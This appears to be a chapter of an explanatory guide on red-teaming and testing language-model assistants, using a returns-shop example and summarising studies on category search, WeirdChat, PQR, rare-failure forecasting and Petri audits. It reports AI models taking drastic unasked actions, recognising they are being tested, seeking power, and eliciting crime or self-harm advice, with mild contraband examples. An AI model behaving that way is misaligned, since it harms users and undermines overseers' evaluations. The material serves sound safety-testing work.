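Rahn and colleagues object that both of these searches optimise individual prompts, so the failures they find are sensitive to exact wording and users are less likely to run into them. A fixed set of test prompts, on the other hand, is usually far too small to catch rare failures.

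### Searching over kinds of query

Rahn and colleagues propose abstractive red-teaming, which searches over categories of queries. A category is a short list of sentences describing a query, such as "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs." This example covers both a question about the weight of a Great Dane and a complaint about the neighbour's barking dogs. A category for the returns assistant might be "The message mentions two orders. The message changes its request partway through."

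The researchers needed one model to propose categories and another to write queries that fit them. They built both from public data:

1. They collected 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets, after removing duplicates and some spam. About half came from WildChat and a third from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of chatbot conversations.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten sentences about each message, covering things like its subject, tone and format.
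3. From each set of ten, the researchers made four categories, containing one, two, three and four sentences.
4. They trained a category generator to produce categories like these, and a query generator to write a message for any category it receives. Both started from the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

The sentences can combine in ways that no recorded message did, so a category generator trained on the shop's log might pair two orders with a change of mind even if no customer had. The query generator would then have to write a convincing message that fits both, and it might fail if it had rarely seen pasted emails.

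To score a category, the query generator writes 16 queries and the target answers each one. A reward model then gives each answer a number, which is higher the more badly the answer breaks a chosen rule. The category's score is the mean:

*R*(*c*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₆) / 16.

The reward model was trained on comparisons in which GPT-4.1-Mini picked the worse of two query-and-answer pairs. From the pairs' scores, *r*_A and *r*_B, it estimates the probability that pair A is worse than pair B as 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). That probability is 73% if A scores one point higher than B and 95% if A scores three points higher. Only differences between scores for the same rule are meaningful, so a score of zero is not a pass mark, and scores can't be compared across rules.

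Searching for high scores turned up many queries that openly asked the target to misbehave. Rahn and colleagues therefore added a filter model, which scores how innocent a query is. If the filter score *f*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*, the query gets the minimum score whatever the target answers:

filtered reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) if *f*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and *r*_min otherwise.

Suppose the minimum score is −10 and all 16 answers in a category would score 5. If four of the queries openly ask for help with a crime and so receive the minimum, the category's mean falls from 5 to (12 × 5 − 4 × 10)/16 = 1.25. Raising the threshold stops malicious queries from counting, so that only innocent ones remain.

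### Two ways to search

There are too many categories to try them all. Even 50 sentences can form 19,600 sets of three, and scoring each set with 16 queries would take about 314,000 queries. Rahn and colleagues propose two algorithms that need far fewer.

Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator, which proposes pairs of categories and becomes more likely to produce the one that scores higher. During training, the researchers base each category's reward on its worst answer instead of the mean, because this eventually led to categories with higher mean scores. Perhaps it keeps the search from abandoning a category that has produced one terrible answer and several harmless ones.

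Query-Category Iteration doesn't train anything. It works as follows:

1. Write queries from random categories, and keep the five with the worst answers.
2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet write five sentences that describe what those queries have in common.
3. Form new categories by leaving out some of the sentences, add some random categories, and write 240 queries in all.
4. Update the pool of five with any worse answers, and go back to step 2.

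Leaving sentences out helps show which ones matter. In the researchers' example, a query about a good prison survival tool leads the target model to recommend a weapon and scores 4.8, while a request for a list of every banana type scores −1.3, so the next description will mention prison. Each search settles quickly near its starting point, so the researchers run 15 in parallel and take the best category.

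Neither algorithm trains the query generator, which keeps the queries realistic. If the word "Ghent" helps cause failures, the investigator in the earlier method can learn to use it every time. The query generator gets no reward for failures, so it keeps writing like the people in the public datasets. A category can reach a high mean only if the target does badly on many differently worded queries.

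But the search can still make the category too narrow. When the researchers looked for abuse by GPT-4.1-Mini, the best category from Category-Level RL included an instruction to be rude and aggressive, a Spanish profanity with red asterisks, and more than ten further details. The researchers acknowledge that the queries grow more alike as a run continues. If each detail held for one query in five, independently of the others, three details would leave one query in 125, and ten would leave about one in 10 million. Query-Category Iteration limits this narrowing by keeping the category to five sentences.

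### How much the search gains

Rahn and colleagues compared both algorithms with random sampling, which draws categories from the untrained category generator and keeps the best. They liken this to simulating a deployment, though it uses generated queries, while replay uses real ones. Each method could send the target 102,400 queries, enough to score 6,400 categories. The table gives the mean score of the best category, averaged over three runs, for two of the four models in the comparison.

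| Rule and target | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No AI supremacy, GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for crime, Llama 3.1 8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| No support for crime, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
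| No religious discrimination, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling in every test. For GPT-4.1-Mini and crime, the gain of about four points from Category-Level RL is large. When two answers' scores differ by that much, the reward model assigns a 98% probability that the one it rates worse is actually worse. Query-Category Iteration usually finished slightly lower but needed fewer queries to find good categories.

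These scores are calculated without the filter, so a category of queries that openly ask for abuse or crime counts in full. They show that the algorithms find rule-breaking efficiently, but not how efficiently they find it among innocent queries. The paper gives examples of those but no comparison.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Russian, for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints. A judge model found that 29% of the answers presented migrants as a problem. The failure persisted when the researchers reworded the request, but it became less frequent whenever they changed one detail, such as replacing Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models pick up accidental links between style, language and behaviour from separate batches of training data.

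### The prison-survival category

With the filter on, the search for queries that lead GPT-4.1-Mini to support crime found a category described by three sentences: the user asks for prison survival tools or items, wants a brief description of each, and specifies a format such as a numbered list.

The query generator turned this into queries that differ in length, tone and detail. One, written without capital letters, begins "what are the 10 most useful prison survival tools". GPT-4.1-Mini gave a list that included a spoon, an improvised blade and a homemade lockpick. Another query is a polite request for 50 tools, and the answer included homemade alcohol and wire that a prisoner could make into a weapon. A third is a request for ten essential items. In the part of the answer that the researchers quote, the model recommends mental resilience and trustworthy relationships.

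If the search had returned only the first query, a tester couldn't have told whether the failure depended on the number ten, the missing capitals or the words "very brief". The subject of the question looks like a better explanation, because the second query shares none of those details and still produced contraband. The third answer shows that the model doesn't fail every time.

People could have good reasons to send such a query. They may be about to start a prison sentence, writing a novel, or playing a game set in a prison. Whether the answer is a failure depends partly on the reason. A novelist may only want to know what prisoners make, but someone who reports to prison next week needs to know that a blade could add years to their sentence. The rule is only that the assistant should not encourage or support illegal behaviour, so two sensible reviewers might disagree about whether a bare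 list breaks it. The developer could ask the same question with the reason included and see whether the answer changes.

### WeirdChat and the ice on the skin

Transluce returned to single prompts in July 2026 with a much larger search. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) published more than 175,000 labelled transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Ultra. They grouped similar prompts into more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, from making up the user's name to encouraging self-harm.

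The prompts came from two methods. One uses the target model's internal workings to evolve prompts towards a behaviour. The other generates a huge number of prompts and tests them all. Each conversation consists of one user message and one response.

Some of the prompts look harmless. One user who had spent three hours scrubbing the kitchen floor asked for the best grout cleaner, and a model called Inkling answered the question and then made a sexual advance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. When asked for a ritual to seal a friendship, Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for serious self-harm.

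The wording may still show traces of the search. The person with the dirty floor mentions being on hands and knees, "a total mess" and "getting so dirty", all of which could be innuendo in another setting. A tired person might use any one of these phrases, but the model may fail only when the prompt contains all of them. Asking about grout without them could test this.

After grouping the prompts, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more responses from each model to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear in about 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. A tester needs about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once. These percentages assume that someone has sent a matching prompt, so they don't measure how many users will send one.

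The search also found mistakes by the judge, Gemma 4 31B, which used a rubric of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each response showed the behaviour. The first rubric for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. Searches often exploit errors like this, especially when the real behaviour is hard to produce.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 leads the model to recommend self-harm, and one in 1,000 leads to harmless advice that the rubric wrongly counts as recommending it. A search through a million prompts will report about 10 real failures and 1,000 false ones. If the search also evolves its prompts, it will soon concentrate on the false failures, because they are the easiest way to get a high score.

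The researchers repaired each rubric in rounds. A person read transcripts that the search had found and marked whether each one showed the behaviour. When the judge's labels differed from the person's, a language model rewrote the rubric to match the person's labels, and this continued until the two sets of labels agreed consistently. This is a good way to remove false failures, because the rubric's worst mistakes show up in the transcripts the person reviews. It is probably less good at revealing real failures that the judge misses, since a search guided by the judge is unlikely to return them.

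### Questions from shoppers

In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent much closer to the returns assistant. The agent answers shoppers' questions about 100 products (vacuum cleaners, nappies, sofas and televisions), and the researchers looked for questions it answers unhelpfully.

PQR runs two searches in turn. The first rewrites individual questions by changing characters, words or sentences, or by giving the shopper a different personality, tone or situation. It keeps the questions that get the least helpful answers. The second rewrites the instructions a language model follows to produce questions. After each round, a model explains which features caused failures and which made the questions sound unnatural, and the next instructions reflect both.

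To measure realism, the researchers had language models from three companies rate how human each question seemed, from 1 to 5. Experts also rated 50 questions from each method, mixed with real ones, on a three-point scale for how closely they resembled a real shopper's question. The table compares PQR with two methods that mainly improve instructions (GEPA and ACE) and two that mainly rewrite questions (TAP and PAIR).

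| Source of questions | Unhelpful answers | Realism, models (1–5) | Realism, experts (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQR | 56.3% | 3.66 | 2.50 |
| GEPA | 45.6% | 3.81 | 2.24 |
| ACE | 39.6% | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| TAP | 33.4% | 2.31 | 1.55 |
| PAIR | 31.6% | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Real shoppers | not given | 4.51 | 2.69 |

PQR found the most unhelpful answers, and the experts rated its questions almost as realistic as the real ones. The language models rated GEPA's questions higher for realism, but those questions were much more alike, and a method can easily score well on realism by repeating one sensible question.

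The last row doesn't show how often the agent failed real shoppers, so we can't tell how much of PQR's 56.3% is due to the search. The agent uses a small model, Qwen3-8B, and may be unhelpful quite often anyway.

Lu and colleagues trace one question about a television through several versions. An early version asks only about the number of audio inputs. Better instructions lead to "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?" The rewriting search then turns it into "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The agent answers that the television has two inputs and ignores the connector. A shopper in a hurry might type the middle version, and people often ask two things at once. The final version drops the "and" between the two questions, and few people in a hurry would write "utilize". The last step may have made the agent more likely to fail by making the question harder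 for anyone to understand.

### Would anyone send these prompts?

The methods differ in which parts the search can alter and which parts it has to leave alone.

| Method | What the search alters | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agents | The model that writes prompts | The model that says how probable a prompt is |
| Category-Level RL | The model that writes categories | The query generator |
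| Query-Category Iteration | A pool of queries and the category that describes it | Both generators |
| WeirdChat | Single prompts | The rubric, once people have repaired it |
| PQR | Questions, and the instructions for writing them | The products |

A fixed query generator is the strongest protection against prompts that depend on an exact wording. Penalizing the investigator for improbable prompts is weaker, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. WeirdChat's rubric applies only to the response, so it doesn't assess whether a person would send the prompt.

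None of this proves that people will send these prompts. Abstractive red-teaming learned from real messages, but people sent most of them to general chatbots. PQR has the most direct evidence, since experts compared its questions with real ones about similar products. But the experts judged only resemblance, and a question can sound like a shopper's even if no shopper would have a reason to ask it.

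Counting similar messages in real traffic would be better evidence. The exact Ottilie message probably won't be in a log, but a tester can have a language model go through 100,000 recent messages and mark those that mention two orders and change the request partway through. A few dozen matches would show that the category occurs and provide real messages to try on the assistant. The tester could then combine the count with the failure rate to estimate how many customers the problem will affect. Rahn and colleagues argue that even a small share of traffic in a bad category should lead to failures in use, but they didn't measure that share for any of the categories they found.

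A tester who has only one failing prompt first has to find the category it belongs to. The shop's staff could rewrite the Ottilie message twenty times in their own words, keeping only the two items and the change of mind. If the assistant still refunds the boots in most of these versions, the shop has a category of messages to count. If it fails only on the original, the shop can set the prompt aside. No log covers exchanges yet, so the returns staff would have to judge whether customers are likely to write such messages.

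## Judging a failure and estimating how often it will occur

The shop now has many failed conversations from its staff, its simulated customers and its searches, and its engineers can't fix all of them before they add exchanges. For each one, they need to know whether it is a real failure, how much harm it does and how often it will happen.

Software testers have a checklist for part of this work, which they owe to Cem Kaner. Atomic Object's *I Found a Bug, What Next?* gives its steps as replicate, isolate, maximise, generalise and externalise, after which the tester reports the bug clearly and dispassionately. Practical Testing's *Investigate With RIMGEN* explains that maximising means looking for a more serious problem with the same cause, and externalising means describing how the bug will affect people. A conversational agent needs some extra steps, because its responses vary between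 runs and the right response is often open to argument:

1. Send the same input many times and count the failures.
2. Cut the input down to the parts that matter.
3. Reword it to see how wide the failure is.
4. Ask who would send it, and why.
5. Ask whether a competent system could have succeeded.
6. Check the test oracle by reading some of the responses it judged.
7. Rate the harm.
8. Estimate the exposure, which is the share of real use made up of such inputs.

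### The boots and the coat

Suppose an engineer applies this to the boots-and-coat message and sends several versions to a test copy of the assistant, 50 times each.

| Version | Boots refunded, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original message | 30 |
| Without the greeting and thanks | 31 |
| Only one email pasted in | 4 |
| Change of mind sent as a separate message | 1 |
| Request for the coat only | 0 |

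The greeting makes no difference. The failure mostly needs two orders and a change of mind in the same message.

A single run of the original would have missed the failure 40% of the time, and rarer failures are much easier to miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 openly harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. The model that judged the answers could have inflated this figure, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 on average would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because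 when another model, Olmo 3 7B, answered the questions, it flagged no answers to 82% of them.

Running each message ten thousand times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs by sampling from a version of the model altered to produce harmful responses more often, then correcting for the alteration. Each harmful response *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure, where *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original model and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered one. For example, a response that is 100 times as likely under the altered model counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so a shop that rents a commercial model can't use it.

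Next, the returns staff write the request in 20 ways of their own, and the engineer runs each one ten times. Of the 200 runs, 90 fail. Rewording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their questions, 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst paraphrase. If the other 24 paraphrases never produced a harmful answer, the average would be below 1%. The failure rate for a kind of message should therefore be an average over the wordings people use. The shop's 200 runs also provide less information than 200 independent tests would, since ten runs of the same wording tend to have similar results.

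A customer who bought two things and changed her mind while typing could easily send this message. To find out whether a competent system could succeed, the engineer gives the message and the order lookup to three clerks. Two start a return for the coat, and one asks the customer to confirm. If the clerks had been as confused as the assistant, there might have been nothing for engineers to fix in the system.

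The engineer then reads the 90 reported failures. In ten of them, the assistant asked whether the customer meant the coat, and the program recorded a failure only because the conversation ended before the customer could answer. That leaves 80 failures in 200 runs, or 40%. Like WeirdChat's first self-harm rubric, the program reported harmless responses as failures. It could also have missed real failures, so the engineer should read some of the reported successes too.

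A wrong refund is annoying but reversible. The same fault might cause more harm in other requests, so the engineer tries a message in which a customer gives a delivery address for a replacement kettle and then corrects it. If the assistant sends the kettle to the first address, the shop should count both the lost parcel and the wrong refund when it rates the fault's severity.

To estimate the exposure, a language model checks 100,000 recent messages for others of this kind. It flags 40, and a clerk confirms 30 of them, so the exposure is about 3 in 10,000 messages.

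### From exposure to expected failures

The engineer can now estimate how often the failure will happen:

expected failures = uses × exposure × failure rate.

With a million messages a year, the shop can expect 1,000,000 × 0.0003 × 0.4 = 120 wrong refunds from changes of mind.

Testers can use the same formula to rank failures that are otherwise hard to compare. For example, they might find two failures in a service that answers 10 million queries a day.

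| | A kind of query | A single contrived prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| Failure rate | 5% | 100% |
| Expected failures per day | 5 | 0.00001 |

The contrived prompt causes a failure every time, but the service can expect to receive it only once in 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that prompt-optimising searches can find failures this rare.

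Testers should reword a contrived prompt that causes a failure before they dismiss it, because similar prompts may fail too. Suppose the chance that any given prompt to a service will be that exact one and cause the failure is one in a trillion. If a million similar prompts are each as likely to arrive and fail as reliably, about one prompt in a million will cause this failure, and a service that receives ten million prompts a day can expect ten such failures daily.

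The exposure and the failure rate must also describe the same kind of input. Suppose a third of the shop's change-of-mind messages contain pasted emails, and the assistant fails on 90% of those and 15% of the others. If the shop treated them as two kinds, with exposures of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, it would still expect 90 + 30 = 120 failures a year. But if it multiplied the 90% by the exposure of all change-of-mind messages, it would expect 270. Testers can easily make this mistake because they usually measure the failure rate on the version of an input that fails most often.

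The expected number of failures is only an average. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on about 37% of days. A first day after release with no harmful outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### When no test fails

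After the engineers fix the fault, they might run 3,000 fresh messages from the log and see no wrong refunds. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: with no failures in *n* tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley, a Canadian statistician. The approximation is very close. The documentation for reliability, a software package for such calculations, gives 2,995 as the number of failure-free tests needed to show 99.9% reliability, where the rule gives 3,000.

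If the shop runs 3,000 tests without a failure, that means a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000. At a million messages a year, there could still be 1,000 wrong refunds. To lower the limit to one a year, the shop would need three million tests without a failure.

The rule requires independent tests with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Three thousand runs of 30 messages don't meet this condition if the shop wants to know about messages in general. Three thousand messages that the engineers used while repairing the fault don't meet it either, because the engineers kept changing the assistant until those messages passed.

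The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Three thousand conversations with a simulated customer, none of which failed, put a limit on the failure rate with that simulator, but not with real customers. A search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because it doesn't choose inputs in proportion to how often people send them.

The rule also shows that the shop's estimate of exposure could be far too low. The language model marked 40 messages and left about 100,000 unmarked. If a clerk reads 1,000 of the unmarked messages at random and finds no changes of mind, the rate among unmarked messages could still be as high as three in 1,000. That would mean about 300 missed messages, ten times as many as the shop found. The clerk would do better to read unmarked messages that contain two order numbers, because most of the missed ones are probably among them.

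### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate consistent with a test that found no failures, which may be far above the true rate. Replay can estimate rates directly, but only for failures common enough to count. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast failures too rare to have appeared in testing.

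They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour. A query that has passed every test still has an elicitation probability, and a query that fails once in 3,000 attempts is closer to trouble than one that fails once in 9 million. The forecast has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
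2. Convert each one to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of *S*, the share of queries that score higher, against *ψ*. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be near the point where *S* = 1/*n*, which is *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Convert this score back to a probability.

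The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, these values tend toward one of three patterns, and the line is straight in the one named after Gumbel. Jones and colleagues have no proof that language models follow the Gumbel pattern, so they test whether forecasts based on it come true.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries and gets the first two rows below. The other two are the forecast.

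| Share of queries at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.77 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.39 | 1 in 55 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.69 | 1 in 7 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by the same amount, but it raises the probability greatly. The tester would probably have seen no failures after running each of the 1,000 queries once, yet the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about one time in seven.

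### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger samples, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the small sample, instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

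| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The line was much more accurate than the bell curve, but its error was still large, at a factor of 47. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the table, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve's in 72%. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

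Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but usually tiny. A smaller experiment was closer to what a developer would want to forecast. The researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5, though the largest sample was only 10,000 queries.

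The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on questions where no prompt in the small sample had raised the probability above one half, which is where a forecast would be most useful. On those questions the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

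### Future queries that don't resemble past ones

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past use or a small beta test will be representative for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people may find new uses for a model as its abilities grow.

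Even when the distribution stays the same, a small sample can miss a whole kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on messages marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 messages per forecast, the typical forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true figure was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

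This was a hard test, since Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries and the range is based on each model's worst result. But the explanation applies to larger samples too. In another experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, a dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of all prompts. A sample of 44 has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts. Random error in a line through ten scores tends to make forecasts too high, while a missing kind of query makes them too low. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict the rare scores if the common ones carry little information about them. They propose training the model itself until its worst failures fall on the line, which requires training examples of the rare kinds of prompt.

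Angell and colleagues report a more encouraging result, but it doesn't settle the matter. They estimated the risk of each of their 7,725 paraphrases, used a random 30% to forecast the worst cases in the rest, and found good agreement. However, each question had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every query in the larger group had a paraphrase of the same question in the smaller one. The shop would have much weaker grounds for a forecast if it used a log of returns to predict failures on exchanges.

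### When nobody knows the exposure

Suppose a tester asks to exchange her boots for a coat that her sister has ordered, and in 30% of runs the assistant cancels the sister's order without asking her. The shop can't learn from its log how many customers will make such a request.

The shop can instead work out how common the request would have to be to justify a repair. Suppose it expects 100,000 exchange requests in the first year, each wrongly cancelled order costs £50 to put right, and the repair costs £1,500. The repair pays for itself if it prevents 30 mistakes, which happens when the exposure is one in 1,000 (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 30). The returns staff may be unable to estimate the exposure, but they can probably say whether more than one exchange in 1,000 will involve somebody else's order. If they think it will be far more or far less, the shop can decide whether to make the repair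 without a more exact estimate.

If they aren't sure, the shop can release the feature but limit the harm from mistakes, for example by having a clerk approve every exchange at first. If none of the first 3,000 requests involves another person's order, the rule of three puts the exposure below about one in 1,000, the level at which the repair pays for itself. But the first customers to try exchanges may not be typical, and Jones and colleagues note that a beta test doesn't account for changes over time. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that the developer can update the forecast as real queries arrive. The shop could do this by running each new kind of exchange request repeatedly on a test copy.

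A failure can also become more frequent once people know about it. The contrived prompt that should arrive once in 270 years could arrive 1,000 times a day if somebody posts it online and people find it funny or profitable. If a failure lets customers collect refunds they aren't owed, the shop should assume that other customers will hear about it.

### When severity outweighs rarity

Multiplying the expected number of failures by the cost of each is a sensible way to rank wrong refunds and lost parcels, which the shop can put right with money, but it works badly for harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a customer has moved away from a violent partner who still knows her login. He asks the assistant where her latest parcel is going, and it tells him. The shop might expect this once in ten years, compared with 1,200 wrong refunds, but the larger number of refunds is not a good reason to fix them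 first.

Even when a failure could cause severe harm, the engineers should still reproduce it, check the oracle and describe someone who would plausibly send the message. Otherwise, they could spend all their time on disasters that no input would cause. But for harm this serious, one believable person is enough, and the shop needn't wait for an estimate of how many there are. If it does use an estimate, it should use the highest exposure that the evidence allows instead of the most likely one.

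Ordinary testing can't rule out such failures either. Even Williams and colleagues, who developed replay to forecast common misbehaviour, consider deliberate stress tests crucial for rare risks. The shop would need 30 million conversations without a failure, or 30 years of messages, to show with 95% confidence that the assistant reveals an address in fewer than one conversation in 10 million. It is much easier to change the order lookup so that the assistant never receives the full address.

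## Finding out what the constraints hide

The shop can rank and repair only the failures that its tests return. It keeps those tests realistic by using constraints, such as a filter that rejects messages unlike those in its chat log. Each constraint removes false alarms, but it also hides some failures that customers will run into. These failures tend to involve unusual messages, which a filter easily misclassifies as gibberish.

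### What a filter costs

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 messages for the returns assistant. Of these, 6,000 are implausible, 3,600 are ordinary, and 400 are unusual but plausible. The assistant fails on 30% of the implausible messages, 2% of the ordinary ones and 15% of the unusual ones. The shop then adds a realism filter. For simplicity, assume that within each group the filter rejects failing and passing messages at the same rate.

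| Kind of message | Number | Failures without the filter | Share the filter rejects | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 6,000 | 1,800 | 95% | 90 |
| Ordinary | 3,600 | 72 | 5% | 68 |
| Unusual but plausible | 400 | 60 | 40% | 36 |

Without the filter, the engineers have 1,932 failures to check, and only 132 of them (7%) are real, meaning that they occur on plausible messages. With the filter, they have 194 to check, of which 104 (54%) are real. At 20 minutes per failure, the checking time falls from 644 hours to 65. But the filter also removes 28 of the 132 real failures (21%). Only 4 of those were on ordinary messages, where it keeps nearly all the real failures. The other 24 were on unusual messages and made up 40% of the real failures there.

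The shop can't see this loss in the results that pass the filter. A filter that rejected 99% of the implausible messages and every unusual one would leave 86 failures, 79% of them real. Judged by that percentage, it would look much better than the filter in the table, although it would hide every failure on an unusual message.

The true loss is probably larger than the table suggests. If the shop trained both the assistant and the filter on the same chat log, the assistant is more likely to mishandle a message unlike anything in the log, and the filter is more likely to reject it. Even within the unusual group, the filter would then reject messages the assistant mishandles more often than messages it handles correctly.

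People can read the messages that a filter rejects, but a constraint inside the generator stops messages from being produced at all. For example, if the grammar for confirmation emails can't produce an incomplete email, nobody will find one among the rejected messages.

### Realistic audits and missed opportunities

A realism constraint can change what a test finds, as in Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios to test a target model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each input before the auditor sends it to the target. If an input looks too implausible, the classifier has the auditor rewrite it rather than discarding it.

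Anthropic also edited the seed instructions, the short descriptions from which the auditor builds each scenario. It added specific names and places, removed statements that nobody was watching, made the opportunities for misbehaviour subtler, and moved them later in the conversation.

The tests covered ten target models. Two models alternated as auditor, and three judged the transcripts. On Claude models, the rate at which the target wrote that it was in a test fell by a median of 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a model that had written this in 30 out of 100 audits would still do so in about 16 with both changes.

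The measure leaves out any awareness that the model doesn't verbalise. Anthropic expected this unverbalised awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that evaluation awareness in these newer models is significant and not always verbalised.

For most targets, the rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly the same. But several models showed less unprompted initiative, meaning they took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities now came later and among mundane material, so some models missed or ignored them.

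Suppose a model notices a chance to misbehave in 90 audits out of 100 and acts on it in 18. After the edits, it notices the chance in 45 audits and acts on it in 9. The overall rate of misbehavior has halved from 18% to 9%, but the model still acts on one in five of the chances it notices. To measure what the model does when it notices a chance, a tester should count only the audits in which it noticed one. The overall rate is more useful for forecasting if chances in real use are as hard to spot as those in the audits.

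The shop could easily misread its results in this way. If it makes its simulated customers chattier, more conversations will reach the length limit before the customer changes her mind. The assistant's failure rate will then fall even though nobody has fixed the assistant.

### Cues from the task and cues from the setting

Some signs of a test are part of what is being tested, so testers can't remove them without losing the test. Anthropic borrows a distinction from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which separates cues that come from the task from cues that come from the environment. A better simulation can remove an environmental cue, such as a fake-looking tool result. But a request that gives the model a chance to sabotage safety research is a task cue, and testers need it to test for sabotage.

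A filter for the shop's tests should correct an order number like 12345, which is an environmental cue. It should leave alone a man's request to know where his former partner's parcel is going, because that request is the task itself. Anthropic found it hard to make this distinction for Petri, and its classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think cues from the task may be unavoidable. Many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model has reason to suspect it is being tested. If the same tasks came up equally often in real use, the model would be just as suspicious there, and the test would still be a reasonable guide to its behaviour.

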